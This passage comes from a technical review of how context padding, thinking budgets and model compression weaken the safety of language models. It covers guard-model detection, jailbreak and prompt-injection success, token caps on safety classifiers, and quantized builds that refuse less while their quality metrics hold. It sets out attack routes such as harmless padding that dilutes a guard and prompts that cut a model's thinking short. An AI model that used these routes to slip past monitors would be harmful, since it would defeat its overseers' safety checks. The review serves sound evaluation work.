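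Adding harmless text lowers detection more than length alone does. When the researchers filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage, average detection fell only from 85% to 68%. In the six guards they examined internally, adding harmless text cut the share of attention on the unsafe passage to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The margin between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank, and in several models many decisions crossed to "safe". In the margin model, this is a shift in one direction rather than centred noise, so it can remove most detections. Splitting a long text into pieces and screening each one recovered part of the loss.

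Agents' refusal rates, by contrast, do not all move in the same direction when context is added. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful tasks that required tools. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives 10%, while the results section gives half the original level. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

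The padding also made the agents worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero, with a steep drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Counting only refusals would make GPT-4.1-nano look safer and Grok look more dangerous, although both had become much less able to carry out either kind of task.

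## What happens when a model is given less time to think?

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called its thinking, before it replies. These steps take time and cost money, so operators limit them with a thinking budget. Like compaction, a budget does not change the weights, but it removes text the model would have written itself.

### How experiments limit thinking

The crudest method caps the total number of tokens a model may produce across its thinking and reply. If the model reaches the cap while still thinking, the output ends without a reply.

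Budget forcing avoids this. When the model's thinking reaches the budget, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker, followed by words such as "Final Answer:", so the model moves on to its reply. If the model stops thinking early, the program can insert "Wait," to make it continue. Many models also offer effort levels, such as low, medium and high.

These methods don't all vary the same thing. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), on how thinking affects models' reading of "some" and "or", treats the effort levels of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as different modes, because changing the level also changes the system prompt. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that under budget forcing, models sometimes keep reasoning after the inserted marker, and that this leftover reasoning is longer when the cut removes more thinking. A nominal budget of 100 tokens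 can therefore understate how much a model thinks.

### More computation, fewer successful attacks

OpenAI published the first large study of thinking time and safety, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, in January 2025. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much computation the models spent on thinking. Many of the tasks had a clear right answer, such as solving a multiplication problem while ignoring planted instructions to give a different answer. On most of these, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as computation grew. The plots use a logarithmic scale, so further gains required multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount.

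The effect was more gradual when 40 human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of computation, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 21% at the middle one and 19% at the highest. With 80 prompts per level, the sample is too small to distinguish the last two figures. On this evidence, halving a large computation budget weakens the model's defences only slightly, while a very small budget makes attacks easier but still leaves some defences in place.

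Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions:

- More thinking did not help when the rule was ambiguous. Attackers could often rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policy.
- On some tasks, attack success first rose with computation, because a model with almost none could not carry out the attacker's instructions either.
- At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest thinking than on typical ones. Some of these models seemed stuck in unproductive loops.

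An attacker can also sometimes make a model think less, and such attacks worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. The operator's setting therefore does not fully determine how long a model thinks.

### Open models and visible thinking

In July 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using budget forcing to vary their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. The share of tests in which it kept a secret in its system prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for plainly harmful requests hardly changed; Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

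The tasks that improved all had prompts with an explicit rule, such as not to follow instructions found in the data, and longer thinking gave the model more opportunity to apply it. Models learn to refuse harmful requests in training, without a rule in the prompt. If this explains the difference, a smaller thinking budget should weaken obedience to written rules more than it weakens trained refusal, much as compaction does.

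The results reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the thinking itself instead of the final reply. R1-Qwen-14B's thinking stayed free of the planted instructions about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time at 16,000. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance that a text of L tokens contains at least one is

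P(at least one harmful token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has an independent 0.01% chance of producing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A smaller token budget therefore makes this kind of leak less likely.

Whether such a leak matters depends on who can read the thinking and what they want. Anyone who can read it can learn a secret revealed there, but a planted instruction that the model discusses and then ignores does no harm unless the model can call tools while it thinks. In a simulation of such tool calls, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with a thinking budget of 100 tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000.

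### Early commitment to refusal

Models may settle on refusing or complying before they have done much thinking, which would help explain the flat refusal rates. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested this on four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the final outcome from a model's internal state at the first thinking token.

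The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first word of the thinking predicted almost nothing by itself. The signal appeared in the internal state near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Still, the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliances, was only 76 to 88%, so the first token does not always determine whether the model refuses.

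To see when the rest settle, Ri and colleagues cut each thinking trace at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its natural length and sampled eight replies from each cut. If q is the share of replies that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

Eight coin flips would score 0.875 on average, while the models scored below 0.2 after only the first fifth of their thinking. If every cut behaved alike, a score that low would mean that about 19 in 20 replies agreed.

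Later thinking often looked like deliberation but had little effect. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. But 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the reply.

Removing the last four fifths of the thinking should therefore change few refusals. Cutting earlier is riskier, and it is harder to predict whether refusals will rise or fall. Ri and colleagues found that up to 30% of prompts changed their majority outcome between no thinking and full thinking, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Three models tended to comply more with thinking on, for both harmful and harmless requests, so switching it off should make them more cautious. GPT-OSS-20B tended to comply less with thinking on. If refusal has a threshold in thinking length, it is probably somewhere between 0 and 20%,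 a range in which the study took no measurements.

Other kinds of cut show the same asymmetry. Refusal in ordinary chat models also depends heavily on the first output tokens, and *SafeStart* (2026) found that running fewer experts in a mixture-of-experts model weakened safety mostly at those tokens. In one model, cutting experts only for the prompt and first token reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful replies. Cutting them only after that raised the rate of harmful replies by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of three models.

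However, the first fifth is an average, so it isn't a safe point to stop every trace. On general reasoning tasks, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that stopping at a fixed point lost more accuracy than stopping when a probe detected that the model had settled on an answer. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, a set of hard mathematics problems with long traces.

### When the model has to work out that a request is harmful

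A model can commit early only if the prompt makes the harm apparent. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose emerged only when the model combined several pieces of a long text. Thinking effort made a large difference on these requests. The table gives the share of replies that did not fully carry out the harmful request.

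| Effort | gpt-oss-120b, 64,000-token context | gpt-oss-20b, 16,000-token context | Average thinking, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 7% | 311 characters |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 1,949 characters |
| High | 63% | 76% | 3,884 characters |

When the same requests appeared in one piece at the same context length, gpt-oss-120b replied safely 98% of the time. The models could usually combine the pieces, since gpt-oss-20b reconstructed harmless requests of the same form almost every time. In 72.7% of its replies at low effort and 13.0% at high effort, gpt-oss-20b failed to recognise that the combined request was harmful.

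The drop from 60% to 7% is the steepest loss of safe behaviour here from reduced thinking, but three effort levels are too few to show whether it happens at a threshold. The smaller model was far from fully safe even at high effort.

Reasoning effort has no consistent effect on other kinds of judgement. *HireWatch* (2026) found mixed effects on compliance with US employment law, depending on the model and the pressure in the prompt. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no single relation between effort and choices across eight models.

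### Teaching a model to think briefly

Developers can also train a model to write shorter thinking, which changes its weights. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared several such methods, along with a plain instruction to be concise, on 400 HarmBench requests. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Average thinking, tokens | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
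| Original model | 682 | 68.8% |
| L1, which trains for a target length | 553 | 58.8% |
| TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the thinking | 500 | 65.3% |
| Preference training on shorter, better answers | 648 | 65.0% |
| Instruction to be concise | 880 | 63.0% |

The length of the thinking does not explain the safety losses. TokenSkip produced the shortest thinking and lost the least safety, while the instruction to be concise made the thinking longer on these requests. In another 8-billion-parameter model, preference training cut the average thinking length from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised safe replies from 71.5% to 82.2%. The damage in L1 therefore probably comes from what the training changed, as in distillation. L1's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, so that test would not have revealed the damage.

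Guard models can do well with very short thinking. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on explanations of different lengths. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On standard safety tests, the version trained on one-sentence explanations of about 15 tokens and the version trained on full traces of about 300 tokens both scored 0.841. A version trained both with and without explanations scored 0.847 when it answered directly, so much of the benefit may come from training on explanations rather than from writing them out each time.

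Longer thinking did help with custom policies, where the prompt contained safety rules the model had not seen in training. Scores on these were 0.878 with full traces, 0.854 with one sentence and 0.845 for a model trained without explanations. Wu and colleagues likewise found that extra thinking helped models apply a rule in the prompt but did not improve trained refusal.

### When a classifier runs out of tokens

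Those guard models had learned to finish in one sentence. A general reasoning model used as a safety classifier has not, and a strict cap can end its output before it gives a verdict. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked OpenAI's o3 to rate the danger of a text from 0 to 1 and varied the cap T on its total output. The share of replies that contained a score followed an S-shaped curve:

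P(score) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(T − T₅₀)))

T₅₀ is the token cap at which half the replies contain a score, and k sets the steepness of the fitted curve. For simple harmless queries, T₅₀ was 46 tokens and k was 0.173. For harmful queries with text added to evade classifiers, T₅₀ was 117 tokens and k was 0.047. The table shows values calculated from these curves.

| Cap in tokens | Harmless queries that get a score | Harmful queries that get a score |
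|---|---|---|
| 36 | 15% | 2% |
| 46 | 50% | 3% |
| 59 | 90% | 6% |
| 80 | over 99% | 15% |
| 117 | over 99% | 50% |
| 164 | over 99% | 90% |

For harmless queries, the classifier nearly always works with a cap of 59 tokens and nearly always fails with a cap of 36, which is the clearest threshold in any of the experiments on thinking time. It fails because the model uses all its tokens on hidden thinking and has none left for the score. With a cap of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores for 100 prompts. With a cap of 500, they each returned 99 or 100 valid scores and separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

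The exact numbers apply only to o3 with one scoring prompt, and Leong tested only 10 to 20 queries of each kind at most of the caps. The harmful queries also differed in length and contained the added text, so harmfulness may not be the reason they needed more tokens. Even so, an operator who tested only simple harmless queries would see almost no failures at a cap of 80 and might choose it, but that cap would leave most of the harmful queries in this experiment unscored.

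An empty reply contains no verdict, so the program that reads it needs a rule for handling it. If the program counts empty replies as safe, a cap of 80 tokens would let through about 85% of these harmful queries unexamined, and a cap of 16 would let through all of them, with no error message in either case. Leong's program instead counted empty replies as maximally dangerous. As a result, 12 of 31 models in an early screen with a 16-token cap appeared to rate every text as dangerous, including harmless ones.

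Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure of the classifier. A program can then retry with a higher cap or pass the text to another classifier, and operators can track how often empty replies occur. Raising the cap won't always help. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gave no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts, even with at least 200 tokens.

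## Why do perplexity, divergence and accuracy miss these failures?

Operators usually check a compressed model's perplexity, KL divergence from the original or benchmark accuracy before deploying it. All three are averages over many tokens or questions, and the test text rarely contains a harmful request. A model can therefore refuse fewer harmful requests with little change in any of these measures.

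### One decisive token in a thousand

Perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token, so each token in a text of N tokens counts for only 1/N of the result. Suppose that one token in a 1,000-token text opens a refusal, and that compression lowers its log-probability by 3 nats (natural-logarithm units). Its probability falls by a factor of e³, or about 20, for example from 90% to 4.5%. If nothing else changes,

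new perplexity / old perplexity = exp(3 / 1,000) = 1.003

The model goes from nearly always refusing to nearly always complying, but its perplexity rises by just 0.3%, the same increase as for llama.cpp's 6-bit build of Llama 3 8B.

KL divergence has the same weakness. If all the lost probability goes to one other token, the divergence at that position is about 2.5, but the average over the text is 0.0025. That average falls between llama.cpp's figures for the 8-bit build (0.001) and the 6-bit build (0.005), both of which most operators would accept without further tests.

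### Text with nothing to refuse

That example assumes that the test text includes a refusal. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) observe in *UniComp* that much compression research relies on WikiText perplexity and knowledge tests such as MMLU. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, which never require a model to choose between refusing and complying. Perplexity on WikiText therefore reflects damage to that choice only if the same damage makes ordinary text harder to predict.

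Perplexity sometimes barely changes when a model's refusal behaviour does. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a Llama-3.2-3B copy with half the usual 4-bit rounding error had only 0.5% higher perplexity on harmless replies (a loss of 0.005 nats per token), but it complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often. The change was towards refusal, but the likelihood check would still have missed it. Xu and colleagues proposed an energy-concentration ratio that could explain why refusal changes when ordinary prediction barely does, but they did not measure it.

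### When gains cancel losses

Accuracy can also stay level because improvements offset new errors, as they did in the reward models. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (*Accuracy is Not Enough*, 2026) rounded the language model Teuken-7B to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a set of 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks. Accuracy went from 68.9% to 68.7%, a net loss of about four questions. But 4.84% of the answers, or about 89, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

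Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write this as an equation:

new score = original score + (D / N) · (2f − 1)

For Teuken-7B, 4.84% of answers changed between right and wrong. About 48% of those changes were improvements, which nearly offset the losses, so the score falls by only 0.2 points.

In tests of 28 compressed builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, KL divergence tracked D but was a poor guide to f. Across all the builds of each model, its rank correlation with the average benchmark score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the builds closest to the original model, those correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant, but KL divergence still correlated with the number of changed answers, at +0.94 and +0.55.

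The correlation with benchmark scores was just as weak when Nikolić and colleagues measured KL divergence on other text, such as longer contexts or only the tokens of replies to instructions, or replaced it with perplexity. They tried 14 variants in all.

These comparisons have little statistical power, since only 17 Qwen builds and 16 Devstral builds counted as close to the original. Nikolić and colleagues also set the KL cut-off for this group at a level where the correlation was not significant, which makes the result partly circular. When they instead selected builds that kept at least 99% of the original score, the correlations were similarly weak (−0.07 and −0.23). But these builds have nearly equal scores, so there is little variation for any measure to predict.

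The study did not test refusal. If the original model refuses nearly every harmful request, most changes between refusing and complying on those requests will be lost refusals. A small overall divergence could therefore accompany a real loss of safety if the few responses that change are to harmful requests.

### Which divergence counts changed tokens?

For an operator who wants to know how many token choices have changed, total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. With pₜ(v) and qₜ(v) for the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to token v at position t,

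total variation = (1/T) · Σₜ ½ · Σᵥ | pₜ(v) − qₜ(v) |

If the probability of one token falls from 60% to 50% and another token gains the difference, total variation at that position is 0.10.

Felicio compared both measures with the share of positions where the most likely token changed, using 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included quantization, pruning, layer removal and random noise. The median ratio of this share to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.08 therefore means that the most likely token changed at roughly 8% of positions.

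The ratio has no adjustable constant, and a simple case shows why it is close to 1. If only two tokens compete and their margins are spread evenly, the average total variation equals the density of margins at zero times half the average change in margin. Felicio's formula gives the same value for the flip rate, so the ratio would be 1. In real text, margins become less dense away from zero and other tokens also gain or lose probability, but these two effects roughly cancel.

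The square-root relation between KL divergence and changed tokens, mentioned earlier, can be derived by assuming that compression changes every token's score in proportion to a small number ε. The change in the margin between the two leading tokens is then proportional to ε, and so is the number of changed tokens. KL divergence is zero when ε is zero and is never negative, so it has a minimum there and no term proportional to ε. Its first remaining term is proportional to ε², so the number of changed tokens grows as the square root of KL divergence.

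For two equally likely tokens, raising one score by a small amount δ gives

total variation ≈ δ / 4 and KL ≈ δ² / 8

Doubling δ from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles total variation from 0.05 to 0.10 but quadruples KL divergence from 0.005 to 0.02.

The share of changed tokens equals the square root of the average KL divergence multiplied by a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. The factor varies so much mainly because KL divergence is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. For example, two texts of 100 tokens can both have an average divergence of 0.01. If every token in the first text has a divergence of 0.01, the average of the square roots is 0.1. If a single token in the second has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none, the average of the square roots is only 0.01. The first text will usually have many more changed tokens, even though the reported KL divergence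 is the same.

Wikipedia text is closer to the first text, and school mathematics is closer to the second because the model is nearly certain of most tokens. Felicio compared pairs of altered models whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. Across different models and texts, KL divergence ranked 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation. Within one model and text, KL divergence ranked only 0.2% of pairs wrongly, so it is adequate for comparing builds in a single report.

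The ratio for total variation also held for all eight models tested on a new set of programming solutions. In a later test on three new models, the ratio stayed within the earlier range for 37 of 38 checkpoints compressed with real low-precision formats. It fell slightly below 1 on code for two of those models.

Neither measure shows how the changed tokens affect performance. At the same KL divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens, removing the smallest weights of Gemma-3-4B cut its accuracy at school mathematics by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8. Total variation is also an average over text the operator chooses. In the 1,000-token example it would be 0.0009, so it would miss the lost refusal too.

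### An audit of 51 builds

Kadadekar tested whether an operator could skip safety tests when a compressed model's quality held up. The audit covers six models from four families: Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Of its 51 pairs of model and format, six are baselines and the other 45 are GGUF (34), AWQ (five) or GPTQ (six) builds.

Each build answered 735 prompts that tested quality on tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. Three scores compared the answers with reference answers or rated their coherence. The main one, BERTScore, uses a language model to measure how close two texts are in meaning. Another 468 prompts tested refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. The audit supports the broader point about using quality measures as proxies for safety, but it didn't test perplexity or KL divergence.

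Kadadekar uses the term "hidden danger" for the nine builds mentioned earlier, whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality fell by no more than 2 points or improved. A tenth build is a "near-hidden danger", a category that allows a quality loss of up to 5 points:

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore, points | Change in refusal rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
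| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The problem is concentrated in AWQ and GPTQ, where seven of the 11 builds are hidden dangers. Two of the 34 GGUF builds are hidden dangers, and both of those are below 4 bits. In the GGUF builds at Q4_K_M and above, the refusal rate, as labelled by a judge model, never changed by more than 2.7 points.

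The cut-offs are arbitrary, and a few builds lie close to them. The Mistral Q2_K build, for example, missed being classified as a hidden danger by about a tenth of a point of quality. All the refusal changes are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each was measured on about 220 prompts, so the smallest losses in the table amount to 25 to 30 replies.

The size of the losses also depends on how refusals are counted. The table uses the audit's direct count. By the judge's labels, no GPTQ build changed by more than 51.4 points, so the largest loss shrinks by at least 17 points. No Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Llama build in that format would not qualify. Kadadekar nevertheless reports that relabelling with a second judge model moved none of the ten builds to another category.

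*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) gives another reason for caution about refusal counts. In tests of eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, a corrected keyword detector recorded an average 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. After calibration against human labels, the rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 to 3.0 points. A correction of that size could eliminate the smallest losses in the audit but would not eliminate the largest.

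An 8-point rise in quality after rounding to 4 bits is suspicious. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds each ran in a different program. The audit does not report checking that an uncompressed model behaves the same way in all three. If the programs formatted prompts differently, part of the change in both quality and refusals could come from the software instead of the rounding.

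The audit also has a single author and includes no model with more than about seven billion parameters. It has no human labels, long conversations or non-English prompts. It is good evidence that a quality check can pass a build that refuses far less often, but weak evidence of how common such builds are among the larger models that companies deploy.

### How pooling models hides the problem

For each of the six models, Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across that model's builds. Each of the 36 pairs correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. For example, refusal rose with BERTScore in three models and fell with it in the other three.

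This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would agree on the sign in only one pairing in 32. We would then expect about one such pairing among the 36, so finding none is unsurprising. Each correlation also rests on only a handful of builds. The result counts against a dependable link between quality and safety, but it doesn't establish that the two move in opposite directions in some models.

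Combining the models can create the appearance of a link that exists in none of them, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Here are two hypothetical models with three builds each:

| | Quality scores | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60, 62, 64 | 50%, 45%, 40% |
| Model B | 80, 82, 84 | 95%, 90%, 85% |

Within each model, quality and refusal rate have a correlation of −1, so the build with the best quality refuses least. Across all six builds the correlation is +0.94, because model B is better than model A on both measures. An operator normally compares several builds of one model, so a correlation across many models is the wrong one to use. In this example, an operator who relied on it would choose the least safe build of either model.

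### Internal probes and the wording of refusals

If quality scores can't identify the dangerous builds, measurements inside the model might. Kadadekar tried four on the AWQ and GPTQ builds and their 16-bit originals:

- The change in the model's uncertainty about its first token did not differ between dangerous builds and the others.
- The refusal direction hardly moved. Its cosine similarity to the original exceeded 0.97 in every compressed build, including those that had lost most of their refusals.
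- Changes in how confident the models were showed almost no relation to the wording changes that accompanied lost refusals.
- Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was equally true of safe and dangerous builds.

These tests covered only 11 compressed builds, seven of them hidden dangers, so they could have detected only a very strong signal. Even so, they show that a build can keep the refusal direction almost exactly and still refuse much less. An operator who checks only the direction therefore learns little about the build's behaviour.

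The wording of the remaining refusals was more useful. As builds lost refusals, they tended to stop using one standard opening, and their refusals became more varied and longer. Kadadekar combined four such changes into the Refusal Template Stability Index:

index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The φ terms measure changes in the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly those openings are distributed and the average length of a refusal. The audit scales each term from 0 to 1 across its builds and gives more weight to terms that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. The GPTQ build of the smallest Llama scored 0.43. Its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average, and the share that used the most common opening had fallen by 33.5 percentage points.

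With a cut-off of 0.10, the index marked 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low-risk, and none of the ten dangerous builds was among them. The share of distinct openings alone would have identified nine of the ten. The change in the refusal rate identified only eight, which is odd because a fall in refusals is part of the definition of a dangerous build. That comparison presumably counted refusals differently.

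This success is partly due to Kadadekar setting the weights and cut-off on the same 45 builds used to test the index. In a further check, Kadadekar set the weights using 44 builds and then scored the one left out. The index again found all ten, but the choice of features and the cut-off still came from the full set. Even without this overlap, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The index also needs replies to harmful requests, so its users must already have generated the replies that a direct safety test would examine.

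### When quality checks work

Quality checks reliably catch severe damage. In the audit, the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality and refusals together, so an operator who tested only quality would have rejected both. A GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* lost 9.3 nats per token on harmless replies, which multiplies perplexity by about 11,000. Xu and colleagues conclude that perplexity is an unreliable proxy for safety, and it erred in both directions in their cache experiments. But with a 2-bit cache, all eleven models lost at least half of their refusals, and perplexity rose about tenfold or more in each.

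Divergence is also a reasonable guide to capability once the damage is large enough. Among the more heavily compressed builds that Nikolić and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between KL divergence and benchmark scores was −0.80 for Qwen and −0.94 for Devstral. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models kept their original accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01, and that accuracy fell roughly linearly above that. An operator can therefore reject a build on a bad score without testing its safety, but builds with good scores still need the safety test.

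Some properties related to safety follow capability. Von Rad and colleagues compared 17 combinations of model and compression method, covering quantization, pruning and distillation. Models that kept more of their original performance tended to score higher on truthfulness, robustness and ethical judgement (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90). The correlations with fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant, and the correlation with safety was −0.04. Their safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests. A model that refuses fewer requests of every kind loses points on the first two and gains them on the third, so some changes in refusal could cancel out within the score.

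## Are the thresholds real, or do they come from how safety is measured?

Most of the sharp drops in refusal occur between two neighbouring compression settings, with nothing measured in between, and all of them are based on a label with only two values. Either fact can make a gradual change look sudden. But neither fact explains some of the drops, which are also too large for the simple noise model to produce.

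### How a test can create a cliff

A graph against bit width spaces the settings evenly, although the rounding step more than doubles with each bit removed. If the share of refusals lost were exactly proportional to the rounding step, a model that lost 1% of its refusals at 4 bits would lose 2.1% at 3 bits and 5% at 2 bits. The losses would seem to accelerate on the graph, even without an abrupt change in how the model responds to rounding.

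The yes-or-no label adds a second distortion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the general case. If Z is a continuous score at scale s and τ is the pass mark, a binary test reports

A = P(Z > τ)

For refusal, Z is the margin and τ is zero. Suppose every margin starts near 4.5 and falls by 1 with each cut in resources. The refusal rate stays at 100% for four cuts and drops to zero at the fifth, even though the margins fall at a constant rate. As with centred noise, the drop is abrupt only when the margins are close together, which depends partly on the test prompts.

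Xu and colleagues' cache experiments show this dependence. At 16 bits, the three models below refused 93 to 99% of AdvBench requests but only 65 to 73% of HarmBench requests, so HarmBench probably contains more requests near the boundary. The table gives the share of refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model | Test | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | AdvBench | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
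| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 1.4% | 14.5% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | HarmBench | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |

At one bit above the precision where their safety collapses, Qwen and Llama already show clear damage on HarmBench but very little on AdvBench. Gemma's drop is almost equally sharp on both tests, so it is a better candidate for a real threshold. Results for reward models also depend on the questions. Shewale and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding flipped 12 to 13% of decisions on some adversarial parts of RewardBench, but only a few percent on easy chat.

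### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had the same debate about what happens when models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so researchers couldn't predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these sudden gains came from how researchers scored the models.

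Their argument starts from the probability p that a model gets a single token right, which rises smoothly with size. If a task requires L tokens and counts only a perfect answer, then, treating the tokens as independent,

accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L · (1 − p)

Suppose an answer has five tokens, each independently correct with probability p, and counts as correct only if all five are. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 then raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. A small test exaggerates this contrast, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

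Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such jumps come from the choice of score, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, while a score that counted wrong digits improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

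The same caution about small tests applies to refusal. Gemma's 0.2% on AdvBench is one request out of 515, and its 0.8% is four requests. The flat part of its curve could be a steady rise that is too small to detect with 515 requests.

A model that shifts from barely refusing to barely complying has given the harmful instructions, whereas an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit is still nearly right. Operators care whether the model refuses, so measuring safety with a continuous score doesn't make the loss of refusals less real. It could make the loss predictable, because the margin between refusing and complying would shrink before refusals began to fail.

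### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Later work found transitions that persist when the score is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, the average error at predicting text. On two examination sets (MMLU and a Chinese one) and two sets of mathematics problems, the models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the examination sets, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and both began to improve at a similar loss. The Brier score had also been falling earlier, but Du and colleagues do not count that as progress on the task. Below 2.2 the scores climbed gradually, so the finding is better evidence that improvement has a real starting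 point than that it happens in a jump.

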